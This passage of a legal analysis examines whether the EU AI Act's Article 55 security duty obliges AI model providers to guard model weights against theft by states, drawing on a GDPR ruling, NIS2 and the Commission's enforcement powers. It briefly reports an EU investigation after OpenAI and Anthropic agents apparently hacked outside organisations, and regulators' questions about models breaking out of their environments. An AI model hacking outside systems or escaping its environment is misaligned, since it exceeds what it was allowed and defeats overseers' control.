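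*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, describes this judgment as the first specifically about those requirements.

Much of this reasoning should carry over to model weights. Like "appropriate", "adequate" means adequate for something, and a duty to keep risk at a suitable level is not a duty to stop every attack. If a leading state steals D4 through a chip flaw that nobody knew about, the theft alone shouldn't prove a breach of Article 55. But if the same state's agents walk into the bank in Frankfurt and take the disks, Delmond can't use the state's involvement as a defence, because any competent burglar could have done it and Delmond knew about the problem.

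The ruling is a less reliable guide in three respects. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to take account of cost and the state of the art, while Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act mentions neither. The case was also a claim for compensation, which individuals can bring under the GDPR, whereas the Commission enforces the duties of model providers. Finally, the Court based the burden of proof on the GDPR's accountability principle. A provider that relies on neither the Code nor a standard has a similar burden under Article 55(2), but the Commission would normally have to prove the infringement in proceedings for a fine.

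The scale of harm also differs. VB feared blackmail or kidnapping, which is serious, but a breach of one tax database would rarely kill thousands of people. Under the two-stage test, more severe harm calls for stronger measures, and the ruling doesn't suggest that a provider may run a catastrophic risk as long as its security is reasonable for the industry.

### NIS2

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. It requires organisations in these sectors to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their networks. Its list of sectors doesn't include AI model providers, but it can apply to the cloud and data-centre companies they rely on, and to AI model providers that offer cloud or data-centre services themselves.

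The directive is more specific than the AI Act about how to judge proportionality. The factors include an organisation's exposure to risk, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their social and economic effects.

| | AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | GDPR, Article 32 | NIS2, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adequate | Appropriate to the risk | Appropriate and proportionate |
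| Mentions the state of the art | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions cost | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the organisation's size | No | No | Yes |
| Main concern | The model and its infrastructure | People whose data an organisation holds | Networks and the services that depend on them |

These factors are a plausible way to specify the "relevant circumstances" in recital 115. Of these, exposure is the most relevant to state attackers. A company that foreign intelligence services want to steal from is more exposed than an ordinary software firm of the same size, and under NIS2 reasoning it should have stronger defences.

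A provider could also use NIS2 to argue that the AI Act must take cost into account. The Commission could reply that lawmakers mentioned cost in two other laws and left it out of the AI Act on purpose. Neither argument is decisive. Proportionality applies throughout EU law, so cost can't be irrelevant, but a provider would struggle to show that it may weigh a mass-casualty risk against its budget.

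NIS2 also requires management bodies to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and allows them to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. The AI Act has no matching provision for model providers, but the idea is still useful because accepting the risk of an SL5 theft is too large a decision to leave to a security team.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office can start by asking providers for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the provider for not answering. Cornelißen notes that a false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine. A provider that claims SL4 protection when its defences are at SL2 therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by describing the same defences accurately.

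If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at every level of access that employees have, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. This should allow the experts to inspect a provider's security from the inside, but it is unclear from the regulation whether they could simulate an attack by a state.

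Such an evaluation creates a security problem, because every expert with access to the weights is another person whom a foreign service could bribe or hack. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This might make it harder to detect an intruder who took over an expert's account. The experts must maintain security protocols, which the Commission must check before appointing them, but the regulation does not specify a level such as SL3 or SL4. When the rules were still in draft, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) listed "safeguarding model integrity and security" among the areas that needed improvement. A provider should add evaluators to its threat model, and the Commission should expect questions about its own defences.

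The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. For instance, Delmond might promise to cut the number of engineers with access to the weights by a certain date. In urgent cases, the Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

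These market powers are not well suited to fixing weak security. If the Commission withdrew an American company's model from the European market, weights stored in Texas would be as easy to steal as before, and a thief could still use them against Europeans. The threat of losing European customers may persuade the company to improve its security, but actually withdrawing the model reduces the risk of theft only if the company then makes those improvements.

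Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore EUR 300 million for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, and EUR 15 million for one with a turnover of EUR 200 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, which fits the Court's view that a break-in doesn't prove fault. Before the Commission decides, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

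### What the AI Office has done so far

The first requests, in August 2026, already covered theft. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main point was how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. She didn't name the recipients or distinguish between criminals and states. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, in a document titled "Simple request for information".

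By October, attention had shifted to models that escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office could also learn something about security against spies from the answers, since a thief may be able to copy weights out of a network that a model can leave.

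The investigation may reveal a gap in the law. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin say this exemption covers the tests. If they are right, the Commission might struggle to fine a company under Article 55 when a state steals its most advanced model during internal testing. Recital 115 and the Code both count against this reading because they extend protection to the time before release, but it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce either if the Act itself didn't apply.

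The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the Act's scientific panel and the Taskforce have all done related work, but none has published a view on whether adequate security must stop a state attacker. The AI Office doesn't appear to have done so either. In September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The Taskforce's July meeting covered the monitoring of released models and marginal-risk clauses.

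Limited staff may be one reason. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before enforcement began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. They have to cover every systemic risk, not only theft by states. Judging defences against intelligence services also takes knowledge that national agencies hold and seldom share, so the AI Office will probably depend on member states for the hardest cases.

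### Providers outside the Code, and future standards

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 don't bind a company that hasn't signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the Commission can't hold it to a commitment to wait until the risk is acceptable. The Commission would have to rely on Article 55, which still requires the company to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model adequately.

In practice the difference may be small, because a non-signatory such as Meta still has to show that its security fits the risk, and the AI Office can compare it with the Signatories. A non-signatory has more freedom in how it shows this, but it is less sure what the Commission will accept.

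A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code and much of this case-by-case judgement. The Commission's original request to the European standards bodies concerned high-risk AI systems, and as of early December 2026 those bodies don't appear to have published a harmonised standard for Article 55.

That standard will require a choice that the Code's drafters avoided. It could name a level such as SL4 for models above a certain capability, which would give providers a clear target, but the level might become outdated as attackers improve. Or it could standardise the process of choosing a level, in which case two providers could both follow the standard and still disagree about whether to defend themselves against a state.
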